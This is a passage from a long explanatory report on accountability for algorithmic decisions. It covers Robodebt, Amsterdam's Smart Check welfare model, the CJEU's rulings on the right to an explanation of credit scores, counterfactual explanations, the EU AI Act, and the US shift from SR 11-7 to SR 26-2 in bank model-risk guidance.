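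The Royal Commission also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. In the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government that set up the inquiry went further and accused its predecessor's ministers of dismissing or ignoring such concerns for almost five years. That government had a political interest in blaming its opponents, but the scheme ran for years despite the tribunal decisions, which supports the accusation.

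The government had a financial reason not to examine the scheme too closely. The scheme was a budget measure meant to recover money, and admitting the fault would have meant giving up some of it. The Dutch tax authority was under similar pressure because, Amnesty International reports, it had to seize enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the costs of its detection methods. An organisation in this position may treat each new debt as a success, whether or not the person owes it.

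The Federal Court ruled the method unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the following year. The formula's simplicity helped people who challenged their debts, because a tribunal could compare the average with the payslips, see the mistake and correct the debt. It did little for people who paid without a challenge, and it did not lead those in charge to stop the scheme before the court intervened.

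### Amsterdam's interpretable model

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it developed Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. According to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, the city wanted to avoid secrecy and algorithms biased against vulnerable groups, and hoped to spare honest applicants needless investigations. Until then, caseworkers had chosen which applications to investigate.

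Amsterdam describes Smart Check in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the city's public register of algorithms. It used 15 pieces of data on matters such as an applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves people can read, so staff could see which data had led to a label of "research-worthy".

Those staff also had the authority to act on what they saw. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated, and a third made the final decision. The city wrote work instructions and trained employees to guard against automation bias. It also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights before the pilot, and The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* adds that the city consulted stakeholders.

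Early tests nevertheless found that the model was biased against migrants and men. The 15 data points did not include nationality or gender, but other facts in the past cases the model learned from could stand in for both. The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more and others less.

A common method is to choose the weights so that investigators' past judgements no longer depend on the group. In an invented example, investigators judged 240 of 400 foreign applicants worth investigating, but only 240 of 600 Dutch ones.

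| Past applications | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, worth investigating | 240 | 0.80 | 192 |
| Foreign, not worth investigating | 160 | 1.30 | 208 |
| Dutch, worth investigating | 240 | 1.20 | 288 |
| Dutch, not worth investigating | 360 | 0.87 | 312 |

Each weight is the number of cases there would be if nationality made no difference, divided by the actual number. Overall, investigators found 48% of the applications worth investigating. At that rate, there would be 192 such cases among 400 foreign applicants. The actual number is 240, so the weight for those cases is 192 ÷ 240, or 0.80. After weighting, the rate is 48% in both groups.

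The correction can create a new bias. Suppose 150 of the 240 Dutch cases worth investigating involved women, compared with 80 of the 240 foreign ones. Because weighting makes the Dutch cases count for more, women's share of the 480 cases rises from 230 (48%) to a weighted 244 (51%). The model then gives more weight to circumstances common among those women, although nobody intended to change anything about gender.

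Something like this may have happened in Amsterdam. The city tried the revised model on real applications from April to July 2023. According to The Digital Speaker, a technology blog, the model was now biased against Dutch nationals and women. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, summarizing a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, also reports that biases, including one against women, remained in the pilot and led the city to scrap the system.

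Some of the change between the tests and the pilot could also be due to chance. Suppose a pilot included 300 honest men and 300 honest women, and the model wrongly flagged about 20% of each group. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about three percentage points between the two rates. A city that adjusted its model after every gap of that size would partly be reacting to chance, so it needs to decide beforehand how large a difference matters and how many applicants it must test.

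MIT Technology Review reports that the city found its system neither fair nor effective. The city had expected the model to judge which applications deserved investigation better than its employees could. When staff last updated the city's public register entry in September 2025, it still said that the model did so and that it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry does mark Smart Check as out of use since September 2023.

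Because Amsterdam's model was interpretable, the city's employees could see the reasons for a score, which the Dutch tax authority's reviewers never could. But they could not tell directly from the model whether it was fair to women, because it had no curve for gender. The city had to compare the results for men and women, which it could also have done with an opaque model.

### Did Amsterdam's process work?

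Defenders of Amsterdam's approach can argue that the process succeeded because it stopped the system. The city checked the model for bias before using it, limited the pilot to a few months, kept people involved in every decision and abandoned it when the results were poor. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city also released several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants, in response to a public-records request.

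The finance ministry had been less forthcoming about the childcare model. It told parliament in 2021 that it could not share the model itself because it could not readily turn an IT system into readable documents. It sent more than seventy related documents instead.

The defence is persuasive up to a point, but the city spent a great deal of time and money, and the applicants whom the model wrongly flagged in the pilot bore the consequences. Running the model alongside the caseworkers without showing them its results would have protected those applicants and could have revealed which groups it flagged most. Someone would still have had to investigate a sample of the flags to find out whether they were right.

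Stopping Smart Check did not make the selection of applicants fair, because it left the choice with caseworkers, whose judgements the city itself had considered less equal across most groups. If the city was right, it still has a problem with bias, which is now harder to measure because caseworkers do not score every applicant. Amsterdam could apply the same group comparisons to its caseworkers' decisions.

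### Who found the faults

Someone could read each of the three systems, so differences in readability do not explain why one lasted a few months and the others lasted years.

| System | In use | How the fault came to light | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare model | 6½ years | A tip to the data protection authority, which obtained the scorecards | Staff were needed elsewhere, and it later failed privacy rules |
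| Robodebt | About 4½ years | Complaints, tribunal decisions and a court case | The Federal Court ruled it unlawful |
| Smart Check | A pilot of about 4 months | The city's own tests and pilot | The city judged it unfair and ineffective |

Amsterdam asked in advance how its system treated different groups, and the people who received the answer could end the pilot. At Toeslagen, staff evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it recovered, but the ministry later admitted that they had not thought enough about its purpose and overall results. In Australia, tribunals and lawyers understood the fault but could not end the scheme, while the government could have ended it at any time.

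Affected people had the least information, and a parent who doesn't know that a score exists cannot ask what raised it. In 2026, the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism called for a halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) quotes the commission's warning that citizens "often do not know that they are being profiled".

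The commission's chair, Joyce Sylvester, also wants the government to show that profiling is effective and does no harm. Publishing a readable model would not be enough, because an agency would also have to show whom the model wrongly selects and what happens to them. According to Cursor's *State Commission*, the commission accepts that a halt would significantly affect government agencies but repeated its call for one in its final report.

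## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: trade secrets and the right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right of access to the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation has made an automated decision about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies that sell credit scores have resisted requests for this information by arguing that their methods are trade secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, limited that defence in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

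### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the Court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated CK as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check. The company challenged the order, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told CK. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this information did not let CK understand how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough.

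CK took the city to court. The Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit. Yet in its check for the phone operator, the company had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court saw clear signs that what the company had told CK was untrue.

The court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the personal data behind her score, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. With these, CK could have recalculated her score. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the formula was the real one. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

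### When a score counts as the decision

The CJEU put CK's case on hold while it dealt with a more basic question from Germany about whether a company that only sells scores makes decisions at all. In the German case, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whom to accept.

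Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court held that the article applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring was automated, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the effect was significant. A score is therefore itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

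The Court's main practical reason was that otherwise OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank could not have given her one because banks generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. SCHUFA's scoring also needed one of these justifications. The German court doubted that the national law on scoring provided one, and the CJEU left that question for the German court to decide.

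### Firms that buy scores

After the SCHUFA ruling, the duties under Article 22 fall on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender", the lawyer Ruth Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. A lender that buys scores still has its own duties, and how much it relies on the score affects both companies.

Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a lender's usual pass mark. If the lender approves only 10 of them, the score has in practice decided the other 990 cases, even if an employee signed each refusal. If staff read bank statements and approve 400, the lender can argue much more convincingly that the score was only one factor. The Court did not set a percentage, so a lender that wants to rely on its staff's judgement should keep records of how often staff depart from the score and why.

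Each company may be unable to give a full explanation alone. A phone operator knows what score it requires, while the agency knows how it calculates the score, and a customer needs to know both to learn what would have got them the phone contract. A firm that buys scores can require the agency by contract to supply reasons with each score and help answer complaints. If it agrees to a contract without such terms, its inability to explain a refusal is partly its own choice.

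### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU ruled in CK's case on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian decision she was trying to enforce. It began with the word "meaningful", whose meaning varies between language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch version refers to useful information and the Romanian to relevant information, while the English and German words can mean either understandable or valuable. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another, so the information must be both relevant and intelligible.

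The Court linked the information to people's right to contest an automated decision, which they cannot exercise effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result.

This settled a long dispute among lawyers. The GDPR explicitly mentions an explanation only in recital 71, part of its non-binding introductory text. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) therefore argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to one. The Court instead used the recital to interpret Article 15, which is binding.

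A company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and accessible form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A complex formula, or a description of every step in the calculation, does not meet this standard because few people could understand it. The company still has this duty when its system is complicated.

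The formula in the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself, although an expert could have learned a great deal from it. The Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficient to give CK a simpler explanation that told her to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result.

The Court also said that if Dun & Bradstreet had produced a separate credit profile for the phone operator, CK was entitled to see it. If its result differed from the one the company had given her, the company had to explain the procedure it used to produce the operator's profile.

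Like US credit law, the GDPR therefore requires a faithful explanation but not an interpretable model. A company can keep using an opaque model if it can find out how the model used people's data and explain this to them in plain words.

### Who decides what stays secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known in the relevant field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Under recital 63 of the GDPR, the right of access should not adversely affect trade secrets, but protecting them should not result in "a refusal to provide all information".

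Austrian law went further and generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because a data protection authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted for checking CK's score.

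This procedure does not make a company's secrets public. Staff at a data protection authority have a duty of professional secrecy, and a court can restrict who sees confidential documents. CK might never see Dun & Bradstreet's formula, but a court-appointed expert could use it to check whether the company's explanation was true.

This division of labour is sensible, because most applicants could not check a formula anyway and a company has no good reason to keep it from an official who is bound to secrecy. But it works only if people are willing to complain and authorities can judge the answer. Few customers would spend years in court over a €10 phone contract, and the Vienna court needed outside help to work out what to ask for.

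### Finding the closest change

The simpler answer the Court suggested is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues proposed such explanations for automated decisions in 2017, although the judgment does not cite their work. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. The explanation describes how the result depends on facts about the person, so the person does not have to understand how the model works internally.

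Many changes could reverse a refusal, and the researchers look for the smallest. Their software searches for altered data x′ that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output the applicant would need. The first part penalises altered data that misses this target. The software raises λ until the result comes close enough. The second part, d, measures how far the altered data is from the real data:

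d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

The software divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between one person's value and the median. Without this step, a £1,000 change in income would count a thousand times as much as a one-year change in time at a job. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce explanations that alter only a few features.

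Suppose the invented lender refuses an applicant because the model estimates a 14% risk of default, above the 10% cut-off. The applicant earns £28,000, owes £6,000 on credit cards and has been in their job for one year. The software finds four changes that would each bring the risk just below 10%.

| Change | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £34,000 | £8,000 | 0.75 |
| Income rises to £31,000 and card debt falls to £5,000 | £8,000 and £2,000 | 0.88 |
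| Card debt falls to £4,000 | £2,000 | 1.00 |
| Time in the job rises to four years | 2 years | 1.50 |

The smallest change by this measure is the rise in income, so the lender would state in the letter that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £34,000. If the applicant earns £36,000, they can see that the lender has the wrong figure and ask it to correct the record and reconsider.

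For an applicant whose data is correct, paying off £2,000 of card debt may be much easier than getting a £6,000 raise. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals and considering which facts they can change. Even then, doing what the letter describes does not guarantee approval. The applicant might get the raise by changing jobs, which would reduce their time in the job to zero. The researchers' method does not anticipate such side effects because it treats each feature as independent of the others. The lender might also have retrained the model by the time the applicant reapplies.

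For some models, such as the complex ones in FinRegLab's tests, there may be no counterfactual short enough to act on.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, admission test score and race. The network had 941 weights, far too many to explain one by one. For each student, they asked what changes to this data would have produced an average predicted grade. The answers for one Black student depended on how they measured the distance between the student's actual data and the changed data.

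| | Previous grade average | Test score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's real data | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Smallest squared change | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Smallest squared change, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Smallest absolute change, divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The first answer would require a grade average above the top of the usual four-point scale. The other two are more realistic, but only one of them would require the student's grades to change. As with the reference group in SHAP, someone has to make a technical choice that affects the explanation the person receives.

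All three answers show that the network penalised this student for being Black. A white student with a low predicted grade learned only that a test score of 34.9 would have been enough, which was true but did not reveal that the same network used race. The researchers point out that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on it, but race may still have mattered when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

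The same problem can arise in a loan refusal. Suppose the applicant who earns £28,000 could have faced either of two models.

| Minimum income for approval | Applicant's district | Other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | £34,000 | £34,000 |
| Model B | £34,000 | £25,000 |

Under both models, the lender can truthfully tell the applicant that an income of £34,000 would have been enough. Under Model B, the applicant would also have got the loan by living in a different district, and if the applicant's district is home mainly to one ethnic group, the model may discriminate unlawfully. A lender that chooses which counterfactual to send can leave out the one about the district.

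The CJEU's ruling makes such an omission harder, because the applicant must be able to understand which personal data the company used. Under Model B, the lender would have to disclose that it had used the address. The applicant could then ask what difference the address made, though they could not learn this from the list of data alone. An authority with access to the model could run the same application with different addresses, or compare refusals across districts. Wachter and colleagues themselves think large-scale statistical analysis is a better way to find systematic bias than explaining individual decisions.

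### How companies and claimants can use the judgment

Dun & Bradstreet argued in Austria that it had told CK enough and could keep the rest secret. After the judgment, a scoring company can no longer rely on a general claim of secrecy, but it does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm. A short counterfactual explanation may be enough if the national court agrees.

Claimants can cite the requirement that the explanation cover what the company actually did. Someone in CK's position can compare the explanation with the result and demand that the company account for any mismatch. They can also insist that an independent authority examine whatever the company wants to withhold.

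The Court wanted the explanation to be concise and said that a formula alone would not satisfy the duty. Some commentators nevertheless read the judgment as demanding more detail. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says companies must provide "detailed information on the data and formulas", and the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes a "comprehensive right to information".

The Court did not address each item on the expert's list, so it left room for a national court to require more than a counterfactual. A reasonable compromise would be to give the applicant a list of the data used and several counterfactuals, and to give the formula to the authority. The applicant could then act on this information, and the authority could check that it was true.

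### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also covers some decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. It lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and four of its articles are relevant to whether a lender can oversee and explain such a system.

Article 13 requires the system's provider to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that describe its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Neither article requires that people be able to follow the model's inner workings.

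The other two articles concern the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, a lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. Article 86 lets people who suffer certain adverse decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online compliance guide, notes that the provider does not have to answer these requests itself.

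| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The organisation that made the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The organisation that used the system to reach its decision |
| Decisions a person made with a system's help | Not covered, unless the score effectively decided the outcome | Covered |
| Systems that detect financial fraud | No general exemption | Exempt |

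A phone company that buys only a score might still argue that the agency, not the phone company, is using the system. Lawmakers wrote Article 86 with a single deployer in mind, so it may not close the gap between agency and buyer that the CJEU addressed in the SCHUFA case.

Because of the fraud exemption, a bank that uses one model to assess loans and another to block suspicious payments has to meet the high-risk requirements only for the first. The cardholder whose camera purchase the bank blocked could not use Article 86. The GDPR could still apply, but the cardholder would have to show that the block affected them significantly, which would be easier for someone who had lost their whole account.

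### Which rules apply, and when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but days earlier the EU postponed most of them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Articles 13, 14 and 26 will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

Even then, they will not cover a system that is already on the market or in use by that date unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor could keep selling an old scoring system without meeting the requirements. Lenders and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining a model changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

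It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The postponement names only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. According to the amended text of *Article 113*, published by the compliance company Holistic AI, provisions without their own date apply from 2 August 2026. On that reading, refused applicants can already demand an explanation.

A lender has two arguments against this. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. The exemption for older systems also refers to the whole act, which would include Article 86. These arguments seem strong enough that a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone for now, and the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

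In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, including changes to Article 22, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, saw the Article 22 changes as weakening a key safeguard. In *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), EDRi reported that an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped those changes.

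The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. It must now negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until the two agree on a text and it takes effect, companies have to answer requests like CK's under the existing Articles 15 and 22, as the CJEU has interpreted them.

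## Bank supervisors' rules on models: from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

CK spent years in court trying to get an explanation of one credit score, but a bank's supervisor can inspect its models without waiting for a customer to complain. US supervisors publish guidance on what they look for when they examine how banks manage model risk, which is the risk of harm from decisions that rely on a wrong or misused model. For fifteen years the main document was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). In April 2026, supervisors replaced it with SR 26-2, which gives banks more room to use opaque models and supervisors fewer grounds to criticise how banks manage them.

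### What SR 11-7 asked of a bank

The Federal Reserve wrote SR 11-7 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In the full text, the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the agencies told banks to validate their models in three ways.

Validators check conceptual soundness by examining whether a model's design makes sense. The bank should have evidence for the model's theory, assumptions, data and choice of variables, and should compare the design with alternatives. Its documentation should let someone who has never seen the model understand how it operates.

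Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as customers and markets change. It includes benchmarking, which means comparing the model's output with another model's, and tracking overrides, where staff reject the output. If overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revising.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what later happened. Suppose the invented lender's model predicts that 4% of its 7,000 borrowers, or 280 people, will default. Chance alone would typically move the actual number about 16 above or below that. If 330 borrowers defaulted, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the lender should look for a fault in the model or a change in its customers.

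All of this depends on effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. The OCC and the Federal Reserve suggested judging influence by whether the bank had changed models after validation. They were wary of relying on a model's users, because users are less likely to question results that benefit them. The Dutch and Australian benefit agencies, which counted recovered money as success, had the same problem.

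Banks also had to review each model at least once a year, and their control staff needed the authority to restrict its use.

### Why opaque models strained the first test

A bank can monitor an opaque model and compare its predictions with outcomes without knowing how it works, but assessing its conceptual soundness is harder. A validator reviewing a scorecard with twelve factors can ask why each one is there and whether it moves the score in a sensible direction. In the fraud model with 250 trees, people chose the training data, the 87 features and the maximum depth of the trees, and can defend those choices. But the learning algorithm set the tests inside the trees, and nobody can give a reason for each of up to 16,000 endpoints.

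The sensitivity analysis described in SR 11-7 offered some help. The bank changes an input slightly and checks that the output stays within the expected range, then varies several inputs together to look for unexpected interactions. A model with 87 features has 3,741 pairs of features and 105,995 groups of three. A computer can test them all, but a person still has to decide which results are wrong.

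Reviewing a model's conceptual soundness matters most where outcomes cannot reveal a mistake. The hypothetical lender's model would have passed outcomes analysis even if it was wrong about the self-employed, so the validators' best chance of catching the error was to review its design.

SR 11-7 also told banks to check that their data represented their portfolio or the market. This lender would have had to compare its data with everyone who applies, not just with its portfolio, because the applicants it refuses are missing from both the data and the portfolio.

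### What SR 26-2 changed

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The full text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Definition of a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only complex methods, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
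| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences, including damage to the bank's reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
| Conceptual soundness | Evidence for the theory, assumptions, data and calculations | Evidence for the main design choices, with other assessments where examining the theory is less practical |
| Validators | Generally people who did not build the model and do not use it | Rigour matters more than the validators' place in the organisation |
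| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Use before full validation | Only with other controls, and after telling senior management | Possible for reasons such as urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Failure to follow the guidance | Banks should confirm that they conform | No supervisory criticism for this alone |

The new wording on conceptual soundness is easier to apply to opaque models. For some models, the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. A bank with a 250-tree model could therefore examine it with SHAP, or compare it with a simpler model, instead of devising a theory to explain rules that an algorithm found.

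But these two alternatives test different things. Suppose the invented lender benchmarks its model against a scorecard trained on the same past borrowers. Most of those borrowers were employees, so the scorecard will probably agree with the model in wrongly penalising the same self-employed applicants. A chart of SHAP values across all applicants would at least show how heavily months without a salary counted. SR 11-7 warned that close agreement with a benchmark can give a bank false comfort, but SR 26-2 has no such warning.

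The agencies also set no standard for how faithful an interpretability measure must be. A bank could use LIME, which did poorly in FinRegLab's tests on complex models, and still say it had followed the guidance.

The narrower definition of a model leaves out simple calculations that can do great harm. A rule that flags three large cash deposits in ten days no longer counts as a model, and neither would a formula like Robodebt's, which did great harm in Australia. SR 26-2 leaves tools outside its scope to each bank's ordinary controls. This spares banks from validating every spreadsheet, though SR 11-7 had singled out spreadsheets as especially prone to model risk.

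Defining model risk by its financial consequences also leaves out most of the harm to customers. A wrongly refused applicant counts only if the refusal costs the bank money, for example through lost business or a lawsuit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that other countries' model-risk guidelines also did not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers a model affects. In the United States, an applicant has to rely on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act instead.

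### The handbook that supervisors withdrew

When supervisors adopted SR 26-2, they also withdrew several older documents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the 2021 statement on money-laundering models, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the OCC's examiner handbook on model risk.

The handbook covered opacity in more detail than SR 11-7 did. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it defined explainability as the extent to which bank staff reasonably understood an AI system's processes and results. Examiners were to check whether a bank considered explainability when rating a model's risk. For models that were hard to evaluate, the handbook required a judgment on whether the level of explainability suited the model's use.

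That last test was vague, but it required a bank to take a position that an examiner could question. SR 26-2 mentions interpretability once, as one possible way to assess a design. It does not call for the bank to decide how much interpretability a particular use requires.

### What supervisors can still enforce

Like SR 26-2, SR 11-7 was guidance, but the agencies wrote it as a set of expectations. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from managing model risk badly.

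A lender that sends applicants false reasons can therefore still face action for breaking the law, and one whose faulty credit model exposes it to heavy losses may be engaging in an unsafe practice. But an examiner can no longer criticise a bank simply for ignoring the guidance. If a bank has never validated its fraud model but has had no unusual losses, the examiner would have to show that the failure to validate was unsafe or unlawful. That is difficult before the model fails, when criticism would be most useful.

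The OCC and the FDIC have also changed what counts as an unsafe or unsound practice, in a rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Speeds Up Bank Appeals to Keep Finance Fair*, a summary written for consumers, the rule is meant to direct attention to large financial risks and away from minor paperwork. A missing validation report can look like minor paperwork if the model has not yet gone wrong.

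Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, which reproduces an OCC announcement, presents the new standards as a way to focus on problems that materially affect a bank's safety or compliance with the law. The standards also let the OCC escalate against a large bank over practices that would not trigger a similar response at a small one. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for criticizing banks, and warns that they could obstruct oversight as AI increases the risks.

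Banks with $30 billion or less in assets are generally outside SR 26-2, unless they have many complex models or do business that community banks traditionally don't. State examiners may still ask them about AI. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI.

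### The promised request for information

In April, the OCC wrote that the agencies would "in the near future" ask for public comment on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. They do not appear to have done so, though the evidence is incomplete. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) for late August to 11 September include a proposal on third-party risk but no such request. In September, Pape (2026) wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction.

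On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI. Under a footnote in the framework (OCC, 2026), SR 26-2's principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework matters little for a card-fraud model made of decision trees. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of several factors a bank could consider when classifying an AI system's risk, and the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

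### Accepting less explanation for better performance

US supervisors relaxed their guidance seven months after the Financial Stability Institute proposed a more conditional approach. In the institute's 2025 paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out the irony that, under existing rules, explainability matters most for the models that lack it. Banks rate each model's risk by its complexity, its importance, the uncertainty of its inputs and its possible effect on customers. An opaque model used for an important task gets a high rating and therefore more frequent and intensive checks, including checks on whether people understand it.

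A bank has the most to lose from misunderstanding the models it relies on heavily, so strict rules for those models can make sense. But the rules could also exclude a useful model without anyone weighing its benefits.

The institute's researchers want supervisors to weigh explainability against performance openly. A bank would first have to justify choosing a complex model over simpler ones by showing how much better it performed across quite different conditions. Supervisors could then allow a model that fell short of their explainability standards if it was "unambiguously and significantly better" and the shortfall was limited. They would also consider how risky the use was.

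The bank would also need safeguards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest those in the first column below. Evidence from lending, fraud and benefits indicates what each could miss.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent tests of stability and repeatability, including by outsiders | Scores that change erratically | A mistake the model makes every time |
| Monitoring of outputs | A sudden rise in refusals or alerts | A fault that was there from the start |
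| Stronger data governance | Wrong or outdated records | An unfair rule learned from accurate records |
| Human oversight | A mistake that is obvious from the file | A mistake that reviewers accept because the model made it |
| Circuit breakers that stop the model automatically | Extreme or unexpected results | Gradual harm within the normal range |
| Readiness to withdraw the model quickly | Further harm from a known fault | Harm that nobody has noticed |

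These safeguards detect changes well but are weak at detecting a mistake that was there from the start. All six could miss the problem with the invented lender's treatment of the self-employed. Approving some applicants at random would be a useful addition.

The institute's compromise suits card fraud best, because a bank can show that a model is clearly better only if it knows the true outcomes. In money laundering, a bank seldom learns the true outcomes, so it could easily mistake agreement between the model and its investigators for better performance.

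Supervisors would also need new skills. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand, and that checking the techniques used to explain black boxes is harder still. Supervisors who could not judge a bank's evidence would have to accept the bank's claim that the gap in explainability was small.

### Limits on models that set a bank's capital

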